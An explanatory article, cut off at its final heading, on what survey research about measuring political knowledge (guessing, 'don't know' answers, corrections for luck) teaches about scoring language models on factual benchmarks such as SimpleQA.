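# What survey research on public knowledge teaches about measuring what language models know

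## How surveys and AI tests measure factual knowledge

Political scientists measure what the public knows about politics by asking a sample of people factual questions and counting the correct answers. AI developers measure what language models know in much the same way. The count depends partly on how the tester asks the questions, and survey researchers have argued for decades about how much. Developers of AI tests now face the same disputes about guessing, "don't know" answers and false answers.

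### One fact, six surveys

In *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, Bullock and Rader (2021) gathered the national surveys up to 2017 that asked people to pick the U.S. chief justice's name from a list. Six of these surveys were conducted after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

| Year | Mode | Names on the list | Chose Roberts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Telephone | Roberts, Stevens, Marshall, Reid | 28% |
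| 2012 | Telephone | Roberts, Breyer, Rehnquist, Reid | 34% |
| 2006 | Telephone | Roberts, J. Harvie Wilkinson III, Theodore Olson | 46% |
| 2013 | Internet | Roberts, Rehnquist, Breyer, Scalia, Kennedy | 52% |
| 2011 | Internet | Roberts, David Cole, Kennedy, Larry Thompson | 69% |
| 2012 | Internet | Roberts, David Cole, Kennedy, Larry Thompson | 69% |

Some of the spread probably reflects real learning. The Pew Research Center's figure rose by six points between its 2010 and 2012 telephone surveys, as Roberts became more familiar. But in 2012 the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, got 69 per cent, compared with Pew's 34. The telephone surveys about Roberts all produced lower figures than the internet ones, so the mode of interview may matter too, although a telephone survey about his predecessor, William Rehnquist, reached 71 per cent.

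The wrong names look like a better explanation. Pew's lists named current or former justices and the Senate majority leader, while two of the three wrong names on the ANES list belonged to men few Americans had heard of. The 2006 survey fits this explanation less well because both its wrong names were obscure, but Roberts had only recently taken office. Bullock and Rader then tested the effect of answer options in their own experiment.

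All six questions are closed-ended, meaning the respondent chooses from listed options. The ANES has also asked an open-ended question, in which people were given Roberts's name and had to say in their own words what job he held. In 2012 only 13 per cent gave a full answer, and another 18 per cent came close. These figures are not strictly comparable with those from the closed-ended questions because, as Bullock and Rader point out, naming a man's job is not quite the same task as naming the man who holds a job.

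None of these numbers is a definitive measure of how many people know who the chief justice is. The 69 per cent must include some people who guessed, and the 28 per cent may leave out some who had a fair idea but chose a plausible alternative. Averaging the numbers would not help, because a seventh survey with an easier list of answers would change the average. Bullock and Rader conclude that claims about "levels of knowledge" are ambiguous even when they concern a single fact.

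### The standard battery and the finding of ignorance

Researchers usually measure political knowledge with a battery, a short set of questions with a combined score. In *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) sought to develop a battery that all political scientists could use. They asked 111 political scientists what citizens ought to know, tried 42 factual questions on a national telephone sample of 610 adults, and then analysed 20 questions that 449 respondents to the American National Election Studies had answered in 1990 and 1991. They recommended five of those 20 questions for the battery.

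| Question | Correct | Wrong or incomplete | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What office does the vice president (then Dan Quayle) hold? | 84% | 1% | 14% |
| Who decides whether a law is constitutional: the president, Congress or the Supreme Court? | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Which party is more conservative? | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| Which party had the most members in the House? | 55% | 16% | 29% |
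| What majority overrides a presidential veto? | 37% | 17% | 46% |

(The figures for the conservatism question come from a longer version, in which people placed each party on a scale.)

The interviewer introduces the questions by saying that "many people don't know the answers" and invites respondents to say when they don't know and move on. This wording deliberately discourages guessing. Some testing specialists instead recommend telling everybody to guess, so that bold people gain no advantage over cautious ones. Delli Carpini and Keeter thought the random error from guessing was a more serious problem, especially on questions with only two possible answers.

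Only correct answers count towards the score, so a "don't know" (DK) response earns the same zero as a wrong answer. *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* describes merging the two as the normal practice. Doing so discards a lot of information. Most people who scored zero on the veto question had said they did not know, while most who scored zero on the constitutional question had given a wrong answer. This difference is probably partly because the constitutional question lists three institutions and the veto question lists nothing.

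The battery ranks people well. Its reliability coefficient was 0.71, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent items, and its scores correlated at 0.62 with interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. Delli Carpini and Keeter also ran discussion groups with 21 people who had earlier taken a similar four-question test. A person's test score was a better predictor of how many facts they used in two hours of discussion than their education, income or interest in politics.

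Ranking respondents well does not show how much the public knows in total, because the average score depends on how hard the designers make the questions. One rule of thumb they cite is to aim for questions that about half of people get right, because these separate respondents best. A battery built on that rule will produce an average score of about 50%, however much the public knows.

Scholars nevertheless took low scores as evidence that the public knew little about politics. In Delli Carpini and Keeter's 1989 survey, 29 per cent could name their representative in Congress and 25 per cent could name their senators. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) lists popular ignorance of politics among the "best-established findings of the social sciences".

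A minority disagreed, and *Political Knowledge* (Boudreau and Lupia, 2011) collects their objections. Gibson and Caldeira found that ANES coders had marked people wrong for saying that Rehnquist sat on the Supreme Court without saying that he was chief justice. Prior and Lupia blamed pop-quiz conditions, in which people get no warning, little time and no reason to try. Mondak argued that inviting "don't know" responses penalises people who know something but dislike answering when unsure. Researchers can test these objections by changing the coding, the incentive or the invitation and seeing whether scores change.

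Boudreau and Lupia also object that a voter may fail all the knowledge questions on a survey and still make the same choice they would have made if they had known the relevant facts. Even a perfect measure of how much people know would not settle this objection, because it is about what political knowledge is good for.

### A short-answer test for language models

A language model is a computer program that developers train on a large body of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, and facts that recur often in the text, such as the capitals of countries, affect those numbers enough that the model can later produce them without looking anything up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that models are less reliable on facts that appear only once. An obscure person's birthday,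 for example, can't be predicted from patterns in the rest of the text. In the paper's simplified mathematical setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a test of this kind of factual recall from the AI company OpenAI. It has 4,326 open-ended questions, each written to have a single answer that will not change over time. For example, one question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another is on what day a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. The questions are far more obscure than those in surveys of political knowledge,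 because the question writers kept only those that drew at least one wrong answer in four responses from OpenAI models.

A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst.

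- **Correct:** the reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. Naming Weghorst and adding that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.
- **Not attempted:** the reply does not fully give the reference answer but contradicts nothing in it. "I don't know" falls here, and so does advice to search the web.

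A reply that declines to answer is called an abstention, the equivalent of a "don't know" (DK) response in a survey. SimpleQA counts abstentions separately from errors, while the political battery combines them. Separating them can change which model looks better. In the 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o had higher accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, with 38 per cent against 29 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4o attempted 99 per cent of the questions and Claude only 65 per cent. Claude had higher accuracy when answering, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, with about 44 per cent against 38 per cent for GPT-4o.

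GPT-4o may have known more than Claude. It may also have guessed correctly on some questions where Claude abstained. The three grades alone cannot show how many more questions Claude would have got right if it had always answered.

The research group Epoch AI has since discouraged models from abstaining. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch runs a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions and reports plain accuracy. When it gave models the questions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. Since August 2026, Epoch has added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and promises no penalty for errors, which is nearly the opposite of what Delli Carpini and Keeter told their respondents.

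### What counts as knowing

Judging whether either instruction is an improvement requires a definition of knowledge that does not depend on the test. Bullock and Lenz treat belief as a set of probabilities spread over statements, exactly one of which is true. A person believes a statement if it holds more than half of the probability, and the larger its share, the more confident the belief. They define knowledge as confident belief in a true statement.

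Applied to the four names on Pew's 2012 list, the definition separates people whom a score may lump together. The probabilities here are invented.

| State of belief | Roberts | Breyer | Rehnquist | Reid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Partial knowledge | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Ignorance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| False belief | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

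Partial knowledge means having information that favours the truth, or rules out some wrong answers, without being confident of the right one. Ignorance is the absence of any relevant belief. Someone who is ignorant can still make a lucky guess, because a random choice from the list will be Roberts one time in four. Luskin and Sood (2018), in *The Waters of Casablanca*, reserve "misinformation" for false belief held with confidence, and call any belief held without confidence, right or wrong, "mere belief". The definition of knowledge doesn't specify how confident a belief must be, so the border with partial knowledge is a matter of judgement.

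Luskin and Sood add the condition that a person must hold the belief before the question is asked. Suppose an interviewer asks which party a Massachusetts senator belongs to. Someone who knows only that the state leans heavily Democratic will say "Democrat". That answer is right for Ed Markey but would have been wrong a few years earlier for Scott Brown. In both cases the person is inferring the party from the state without knowing anything about the senator, but the test still gives a point for the answer about Markey.

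Suppose that, of 100 people shown Pew's list, 30 know that Roberts is chief justice, 20 are torn evenly between Roberts and Rehnquist, 40 have no idea, and 10 are sure it is Rehnquist. If everyone has to choose a name, the expected number of correct answers is 30 + 10 + 10 + 0 = 50. If the interviewer invites "don't know" responses and only confident people answer, it is 30. If everyone has to choose but an unknown lawyer replaces Rehnquist on the list, all 20 of the torn group can pick Roberts, and the expected number rises to at least 60. The 100 people know the same things in all three cases, so these differences are elicitation artifacts, meaning differences in measured knowledge that come only from how the tester asked for, rewarded or graded the answer.

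Any score on a factual test depends on what people or models know, but also on their willingness to answer at a given level of certainty, the format of the question, what they stand to gain or lose, and how the grader treats the reply. When men outscore women on political knowledge questions, or one model outscores another on SimpleQA, the gap could reflect knowledge or any of these other factors.

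Experiments can separate what respondents know from the effect of how they are asked, by varying the way of asking while knowledge stays fixed. Survey researchers randomly assign people different versions of a question and compare the groups, because answering one version can affect how a person answers the next. Models are easier to test, because an unchanged copy can be asked the same question as often as needed. Before choosing its instruction, Epoch AI tried nine wordings and the bare question on 12 models. Across the models it re-evaluated, the average share of questions declined fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. The models had learned nothing in between, so any correct answers they gained by attempting more questions came from the wording.

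## Luck in a test score and how to correct for it

Test designers try to remove lucky guesses from a score with the correction for guessing, a formula that subtracts the number of correct answers expected by chance.

### The formula

Suppose each question has k options, and a person either knows the answer or picks blindly. A blind pick is wrong (k − 1) times in k, so W wrong answers point to about W × k/(k − 1) blind picks in total. About W/(k − 1) of those picks should have been lucky. Subtracting them from the R correct answers leaves an estimate of the number known:

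known = R − W/(k − 1)

"Don't know" responses count in neither R nor W.

The same formula works for many people answering one question. In *Using guess*, a guide to a software package for these corrections, Sood imagines 100 people answering a four-option question, 30 correctly and 70 wrongly. The 70 wrong answers imply 70 × 4/3 = 93.3 guessers, of whom 23.3 were lucky. That leaves 6.7 people who know the answer.

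The correction can change how much harder one question looks than another. In Delli Carpini and Keeter's data, 55 per cent knew which party had the most members in the House and 37 per cent knew what majority overrides a veto. The House question has only two plausible answers, so guesses should be right about as often as wrong. Subtracting the 16 per cent who answered wrongly lowers the estimate of those who knew the answer to 39 per cent. The veto question is open-ended and people rarely guess the answer, so its figure barely changes and the gap between the two questions shrinks from 18 points to about two.

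Luck also makes people look more alike than they are. On ten four-option questions, someone who knows two answers can expect a score of 4, and someone who knows eight can expect 8.5, so a gap of 6 shrinks to 4.5. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, note that luck adds most to the scores of those who know least, because they have the most questions to guess on. The correction restores the true gap on average, but it can't identify which individuals were lucky. The person who knows two answers has about an 11 per cent chance of getting six or more right, and their corrected score would then be at least 4.7.

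If everyone answers every question, the correction doesn't change the ranking of test-takers, because each person's number of wrong answers is the total minus the number they got right. The correction can change the ranking only when some people say "don't know" more often than others.

Shen and colleagues estimate the amount of luck in political survey scores using Luskin and Bullock's 2011 experiment, which varied how interviewers treated "don't know" responses. When interviewers discouraged them, 60.7 per cent of answers were correct, and correcting for luck lowers this to 47.1 per cent. By this estimate, luck accounts for 13.6 points, or 22 per cent of the correct answers. Commercial polls may well contain more luck. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9 per cent offered a "don't know" option and about half of the questions had only two choices.

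The 22 per cent figure for lucky guesses is inferred from the wrong answers, on the assumption that every wrong answer was a blind guess. If a quarter of the wrong answers came from people who firmly believed something false, luck would account for about 17 per cent of the correct answers instead.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly, that all the options are equally attractive to a guesser, and that nobody holds a false belief.

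Partial knowledge makes the estimate too high. Sood gives the example of someone who can't name the French prime minister but recognises one of the options as the king of Sudan, and so guesses among the rest. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in the earlier example could rule out one option. They should give 10 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which leaves 20 right and 50 wrong from the other 70 people. Applying the formula to those 70 gives 20 − 50/3 = 3.3 people who know the answer, half the earlier estimate.

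False beliefs make the estimate too low, because the formula subtracts a third of a point for a wrong answer that involved no guessing. The two errors can offset each other. In the previous section's invented group of 100 people, 30 knew the chief justice, and 50 answered correctly when everyone had to choose from Pew's list. The formula gives 50 − 50/3 = 33.3, which is close to the true 30. But the 20 people torn between Roberts and Rehnquist push the estimate up by 6.7, and the 10 who are sure it is Rehnquist pull it down by 3.3. A researcher who saw only the totals couldn't tell that the errors had partly offset each other.

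The real surveys about Roberts offer a rough test. If the formula removed all the effects of the answer options, two lists of names should yield the same corrected figure. In 2012, 69 per cent answered correctly in the ANES survey and 34 per cent in Pew's, both with four names to choose from. Even if everyone else in the ANES survey chose a wrong name, its corrected figure would be 69 − 31/3, or about 59 per cent, and the correction can only lower Pew's. The corrected figures therefore still differ by at least about 25 points. The mode of interview may explain part of the gap, but the formula could hardly have closed it, because it takes account only of how many options there are, not what they are.

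There is also experimental evidence that guesses aren't blind. Shen and colleagues asked 1,253 people recruited online nine politically charged questions, such as where Barack Obama was born. When the survey offered no "don't know" option, respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the right answer suited their party. In a version that offered the option and discouraged guessing, the gap was 21 points. If the guesses had been blind, the gap should have been narrower without the option, because blind guessing helps the less informed side more. The most likely explanation is that many people who didn't know the answer guessed in their party's favour.

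### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can estimate how lucky guessers are from their answers instead of assuming it. Brownless and Keats (1958), in *A retest method of studying partial knowledge*, had already used repeated testing to study the knowledge behind an answer. Cor and Sood (2016), in *Guessing and Forgetting*, use it to measure learning by having the same people answer the same question before and after something that might teach them the answer, such as a debate.

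Their method is a latent class model, which sorts people into groups nobody can observe directly, here those who know the answer and those who guess. In *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood set out the simplest version, for questions without a "don't know" option. They assume that nobody forgets an answer in the short time between the two tests, so anyone who is right on the first and wrong on the second must have been guessing both times.

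In an invented example with 1,000 people, 400 guess both times, 200 learn the answer in between and 400 know it all along, and a guess is right a quarter of the time. The table follows from these numbers and Cor and Sood's equations.

| Before | After | Guessed twice | Learned | Knew throughout | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | 225 | 0 | 0 | 225 |
| Right | Wrong | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
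| Wrong | Right | 75 | 150 | 0 | 225 |
| Right | Right | 25 | 50 | 400 | 475 |

A researcher sees only the totals. The 300 people who were wrong afterwards were all guessers, and 75 of them had been right before, so the chance of a lucky guess is 75/300, or 0.25. The number of correct answers rose from 550 to 700, an apparent gain of 150 that leaves out the 50 learners who had guessed correctly the first time. Dividing 150 by the chance of an unlucky guess, 0.75, gives the true gain of 200.

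The ordinary correction would also give 200 learners here, because the chance of a lucky guess happens to be one in four. It goes wrong when the distractors (the wrong options) are weak. If guessers in the same groups were right 40 per cent of the time, the ordinary correction would give 520 people who knew the answer beforehand and 160 who learned it. The two-wave model would still give 400 and 200.

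But Cor and Sood's model keeps some of the old assumptions. It doesn't account for partial knowledge or false belief, and it treats the two guesses as independent. Someone who makes the same lucky guess twice looks just like someone who knew the answer, and people who are firmly wrong both times cause the model to underestimate how often guesses are right.

Cor and Sood applied a fuller version, which also handles "don't know" responses, to data from Deliberative Polls. In these events, a sample of citizens discusses an issue and answers questions before and after. Many of the questions were true or false, such as whether Princess Anne was next in line to the throne. Adjusting for guessing raised the estimates of learning by about 13 per cent. It also halved the gap in political knowledge between men and women before the discussions and eliminated the gap in how much they learned. If the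 model is right, about half of the initial gap was an artifact of how the questions elicited knowledge.

### Scoring probabilities instead of choices

Both methods treat partial knowledge as a nuisance. In 1965 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring it by asking test-takers to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004) quotes his premise: "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible."

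The proposal only works if students get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a student thinks A is 70 per cent likely to be right. If the score were the probability placed on the right answer, an honest report would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while claiming to be certain of A would average 0.70, so the student would do better by exaggerating.

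The Brier score removes this incentive. It is a penalty calculated by squaring the difference between each stated probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others) and adding up the results. The honest student now expects a penalty of 0.42 and the exaggerating one 0.60. In general, someone who believes A with probability q and reports p expects a penalty of 2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 4(p − q), so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. Shuford, Albert and Massengill worked out the conditions under which a scoring system has this property, and found that the number of such systems for two-option questions is practically unlimited.

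The table shows each score for the four states of belief about the chief justice from the previous section. The choice columns give the expected result for a person who must pick the name they think is most likely, choosing at random if names are tied.

| State of belief | Points for choosing | After correction for guessing | Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge (0.95 on Roberts) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
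| Partial knowledge (torn between Roberts and Rehnquist) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Ignorance (0.25 on each name) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| False belief (0.90 on Rehnquist) | 0.00 | −0.33 | 1.71 |

The choice scores separate these people only on average, over many questions. On a single question, the torn person and the ignorant one may both say "Roberts" and earn the same point as the person who knows. We could tell them apart from that one question by asking for their probabilities, if they can put their uncertainty into numbers.

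### Seven ways to score a language model

Educators have designed many such schemes but rarely use them, partly because they make students anxious. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) points out that language models don't have this problem and tries several of the schemes on 31 models, the newest from December 2025. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). Each prompt explained how to respond and how the answers would be scored.

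The last column below shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models on ARC agrees with their ranking by plain accuracy, where 1 means perfect agreement. The first row is a control in which only the wording of the instructions changed.

| Scheme | What the model does | Points | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded accuracy prompt | Picks an answer | 1 if right | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | Picks an answer or abstains | 1 if right, −1/(k − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 |
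| Confidence marking | Picks an answer and low, medium or high confidence | 1, 2 or 3 if right; 0, −2 or −6 if wrong | 0.95 |
| Point allocation | Gives every option a probability | Based on the Brier score | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | Tries again after each wrong answer | 1 for the first try, falling to 0 for the last | 0.86 |
| Elimination | Lists options it thinks are wrong | Share of distractors listed, or 0 if the right answer is among them | 0.80 |
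| Elimination with penalty | Lists options it thinks are wrong | 1/(k − 1) per distractor, −1 for the right answer | 0.80 |

Negative marking is the correction for guessing, with test-takers told about it in advance. It changed the ranking of models on ARC no more than rewording the prompt did. This follows from the algebra when most models answer nearly every question, as they did on the easier tests.

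It did matter for models that abstained a lot. Cohere's Command R+, which had the highest abstention rate on all three tests, scored 75.1 per cent on MMLU by plain accuracy. The formula, with four options per question, lowers that to 66.8. When the model could abstain, it scored 61.8. A blind guess earns zero on average under this rule, so answering with even slight knowledge raises the expected score. Command R+ probably lost points by abstaining on questions where it would have done better than chance.

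The schemes that credit partial knowledge changed the rankings more, and *Check The Scoreboard* takes this as evidence that they measure different abilities. But some of the changes seem to have other causes. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5 per cent of the ARC questions right but scored zero on point allocation. A model that can usually pick the right option should be able to put some weight on it, so its replies probably didn't follow the required format. GLM-4.6's score under the same scheme was half its accuracy, and it fell from 14th place to 30th. This drop accounts for more than a third of the disagreement between the two rankings on ARC. The point-allocation prompt also told models that more weight on the correct answer meant a higher score, without stating the Brier formula. This could encourage the exaggeration that de Finetti's approach is meant to prevent.

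Answer-until-correct scores agreed best with LLM Arena, a website where users vote for the model whose reply they prefer. These scores need careful interpretation because lucky guesses can raise them a lot. A blind guesser who never repeats an option averages 0.5, however many options there are. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5.2 scored 0.39 by accuracy and 0.83 by this method, so the difference comes partly from the extra attempts.

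### Which wrong answer a model picks

There is a way to get probabilities from a language model without asking for them. Before it writes a word, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, including the letters A, B, C and D. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, recorded these probabilities for 189 language models on 31,554 questions from 14 tests, with between two and ten options each. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts how each language model spreads its probability over the options. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of an option is proportional to

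exp[(1 − G) × s × (aθ + c + d) + G × r]

Here θ is the language model's ability, c is the option's general attractiveness, and a determines how that attractiveness changes with ability. The model's preference for a position on the list, regardless of what is written there, is d, and s is how sharply the model concentrates its probability on the most likely options.

The remaining terms describe guessing. G is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as a question gets harder relative to the language model's ability. As G grows, the language model's answer depends less on the content of the options and more on r, a fallback set of preferences for particular positions. Each language model has its own r.

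Fei and colleagues found that knowing which wrong option a model chose, and not only that it was wrong, roughly doubled the information an average question gives about ability. If wrong answers were blind guesses among equally attractive options, the choice would add no information. On one ARC question, the right answer is the Sun, and choosing Saturn is a sign of partial knowledge. They also estimated ability from the wrong answers alone, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking based on all the data. Some of that agreement may come from which questions a model got wrong rather than which wrong options it chose.

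The evidence on fallback behaviour is less clear. Fei and colleagues' full statistical model correctly predicted the chosen option in 70.7 per cent of held-out cases. Removing the fallback terms lowered this to 70.5 per cent, and removing position preference instead lowered it to 70.6. Removing both, along with sharpness, lowered it to 65.7. The terms seem to account for some of the same choices, so it is hard to say how much each kind of behaviour matters.

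A preference for certain positions causes less trouble for the correction formula than attractive distractors do. A language model that always falls back on option A gets hard questions right only when the answer is A. If the test spreads its right answers evenly over four positions, the model still gets one in four of these questions right, and the formula works for the total score. Shuffling the options doesn't correct for a distractor that draws models with partial knowledge or a false belief.

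Fei and colleagues had the language models answer without writing out any reasoning. Models that reason first may favour a particular answer position less often.

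## What a "don't know" conceals

The correction for guessing neither rewards nor penalises a "don't know" (DK) response, so it treats everyone who gives one as knowing nothing. But in a series of articles from 1999 onwards, the political scientist Jeffrey Mondak and several co-authors argued that DKs hide a good deal of knowledge and that surveys should discourage them.

### Mondak's case against the "don't know" option

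Lizotte and Sidman (2009), in *Explaining the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge*, build on Mondak's argument, which has four steps:

1. Some people who say "don't know" have partial knowledge but are afraid of guessing wrong.
2. Other people, who know no more than they do, take a guess.
3. Some of those guesses are right and earn points, while a DK always earns zero.
4. The score therefore depends partly on willingness to answer, which Mondak calls the "propensity to guess" and attributes to personality. It understates what cautious people know, and so what the public as a whole knows.

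Suppose two people face ten questions with four options each. On every question, both can rule out two of the wrong options but can't decide between the remaining two. One guesses and can expect five correct answers. The other says "don't know" every time and scores zero. If the interviewer persuades the second person to guess too, both can expect five.

Mondak recommends closed-ended questions with no "don't know" option, which is the usual advice in educational testing. Lizotte and Sidman point out that testing specialists have long seen knowledge tests that discourage guessing as good measures of risk taking. Mondak and Davis also objected to scoring "don't know" and wrong answers alike. According to *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge*, they considered it an untested assumption that both show an absence of knowledge.

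Mondak and Davis found that discouraging "don't know" answers generally raises scores. But scores would rise even if the people who gave those answers had no idea what was correct, because someone who switches from "don't know" to a blind guess on a four-option question gains a quarter of a point on average. To demonstrate hidden knowledge (correct answers that people could give but that a particular way of asking doesn't bring out), researchers have to show that the new answers are right more often than blind guesses would be.

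The complaint about fairness would hold even if the two people in the example knew nothing, because the guesser would still expect 2.5 points and the cautious one none. Making everyone guess or correcting for guessing would remove that advantage. But the claim that surveys underestimate public knowledge depends on people who answer DK having some real knowledge.

### Pressing people for a best guess

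The most direct test is to ask people who say "don't know" for their best guess. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2007) did this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*. The guesses were statistically no better than chance, and the researchers advised caution about adopting Mondak's recommendations.

A result like this doesn't rule out a little hidden knowledge. Suppose 100 people say "don't know" to a two-option question and then guess. If none of them knows the answer, about 50 should be right, give or take 10. If ten know it, about 55 should be right, which is within the range expected from guessing alone. If 40 know it, about 70 should be right, and a researcher would probably notice the difference.

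A mix of people whose hunches are right and people whose hunches are wrong could also produce an average at chance. But that wouldn't support Mondak's claim that surveys underestimate public knowledge, because that claim requires the hunches to be right more often than not.

Cor and Sood cite several studies, including this one, for an estimate that roughly 3 per cent of people who know a fact still choose "don't know" on a closed-ended question. That is a share of the people who know the answer. The share of "don't know" responses that come from people who know the answer can be much larger. The example below assumes that there are 1,000 respondents and that half of those who don't know the answer say so.

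| | Harder question | Easier question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know the answer | 400 | 900 |
| Know it but say "don't know" | 12 | 27 |
| Don't know it and say so | 300 | 50 |
| Share of DKs that hide the answer | 4% | 35% |

A DK is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance on an easy question. Even on such a question, counting every DK as ignorance would lower the estimate of public knowledge by only 2.7 percentage points. The 3 per cent estimate covers people who know the answer outright but leaves out those with partial knowledge, whom Mondak's argument is mainly about.

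### Discouraging "don't know" from the start

Someone who has just admitted to not knowing may not try very hard when asked again. Luskin and Bullock (2011) avoided this problem by changing the instructions before people answered. In two national survey experiments, they tested whether discouraging "don't know" answers would reveal more knowledge.

Discouraging "don't know" responses produced more correct answers on closed-ended questions, but Luskin and Bullock considered the gain spurious because lucky guesses could account for it. On open-ended questions, the gain was real but small. This result is easier to interpret, because someone who doesn't know what job John Roberts holds is unlikely to guess "chief justice." The blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011) quotes their conclusion: "Anyone searching for large caches of hidden knowledge, it appears, should look elsewhere."

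They also found, as Shen and colleagues report, that a neutral introduction, which neither invites nor discourages DKs, has the same effect as a discouraging one. So a survey can get most of the guesses Mondak wanted just by not encouraging DKs. Luskin and Bullock concluded that researchers shouldn't discourage DKs, and that the only open question was whether to encourage them, as Delli Carpini and Keeter's standard battery does.

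### Are DKs better than wrong answers?

If DKs come from cautious people with partial knowledge, then people who say "don't know" should know more than those who answer wrongly but less than those who answer correctly. Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, tested this with a statistical model that treats correct answers, wrong answers and DKs as separate outcomes and estimates how the probability of each changes with a person's general political knowledge.

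Jessee found that a DK signals less knowledge than a wrong answer. A person needs some information to make certain mistakes. Someone who says that William Rehnquist is chief justice has at least heard of a chief justice, while someone who has never heard of any of the names is more likely to say "don't know". In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse had already used a scale that ranked wrong answers above DKs.

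Jessee's result concerns what people know about politics in general, so it can't rule out that a particular DK hides some knowledge. Someone who knows little about politics may still have a good hunch about one question. But the result counts against the idea that DKs come mainly from knowledgeable people who are afraid of making a mistake, and it fits the poor guesses that Sturgis, Allum and Smith observed.

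Shen and colleagues also cite Jessee for the finding that the tendency to say "don't know" doesn't vary with personality, which contradicts another part of Mondak's argument. They cite Dolan and Hansen, and Kraft and Dolan, for the opposing view that DKs hide a lot of knowledge, and hide more of it for some kinds of people than for others.

### Workers who avoid mistakes

Researchers later repeated the experiment on three online platforms. One was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where many academics recruit survey respondents. There, encouraging people to guess reduced the average number of "don't know" answers by 0.33 out of five questions and raised the average number of correct answers by 0.30. Lucky guesses alone should have raised it by only 0.11.

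If all the new correct answers came from people who would otherwise have said "don't know" (DK), correct answers replaced about nine in ten of the DKs that disappeared. Blind guessing would have made only one in three correct. The gain beyond luck was still small, at 0.19 of a question on a five-question test, or about four percentage points. But these DKs were very different from the ones Sturgis, Allum and Smith studied.

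The researchers' explanation is that paid work had conditioned these people to avoid errors. Employers on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work they consider poor, and rejections make it harder to get more work. A worker who is fairly sure of an answer may therefore think it safer to say "don't know", even in a survey that doesn't penalise mistakes. Comparing new workers with experienced ones would be a good test of this explanation.

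### A cut-off for answering

The results from Mechanical Turk and from ordinary surveys are compatible if people say "don't know" whenever their confidence falls below some cut-off. Graham (2021) uses such a model in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*. If the cut-off is low, "don't know" comes only from people with little or no idea, whose guesses would be hardly better than chance. If it is high, some people who say "don't know" would probably have answered correctly.

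The model also predicts that when many people say "don't know" to a question, those who do answer it will be less confident. In the invented example below, five people are asked two questions, and each says "don't know" if their confidence is below 0.55.

| | Confidence of the five people | DKs | Average confidence of those who answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier question | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
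| Harder question | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 | 0.65 |

Everyone is 0.2 less confident on the harder question, so two more people drop below the cut-off for answering, and the two who still answer are closer to it.

Graham found this pattern in 161 questions from 11 surveys between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of "don't know" answers explained about half of the variation in average confidence among those who answered. It explained more when the questions were similar to one another, and more than 90 per cent in a set asking for opinions of two recent presidents and ten candidates for the 2020 Democratic nomination.

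A high DK rate is therefore a reason to doubt the correct answers too, because more of them are likely to be hunches. But this finding is about questions rather than individuals, and it depends on people having similar cut-offs for answering. If Mechanical Turk workers are unusually reluctant to make mistakes, they will say "don't know" more often than equally confident people elsewhere, and comparing DK rates would make them look less sure than they are.

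### Telling a language model to guess

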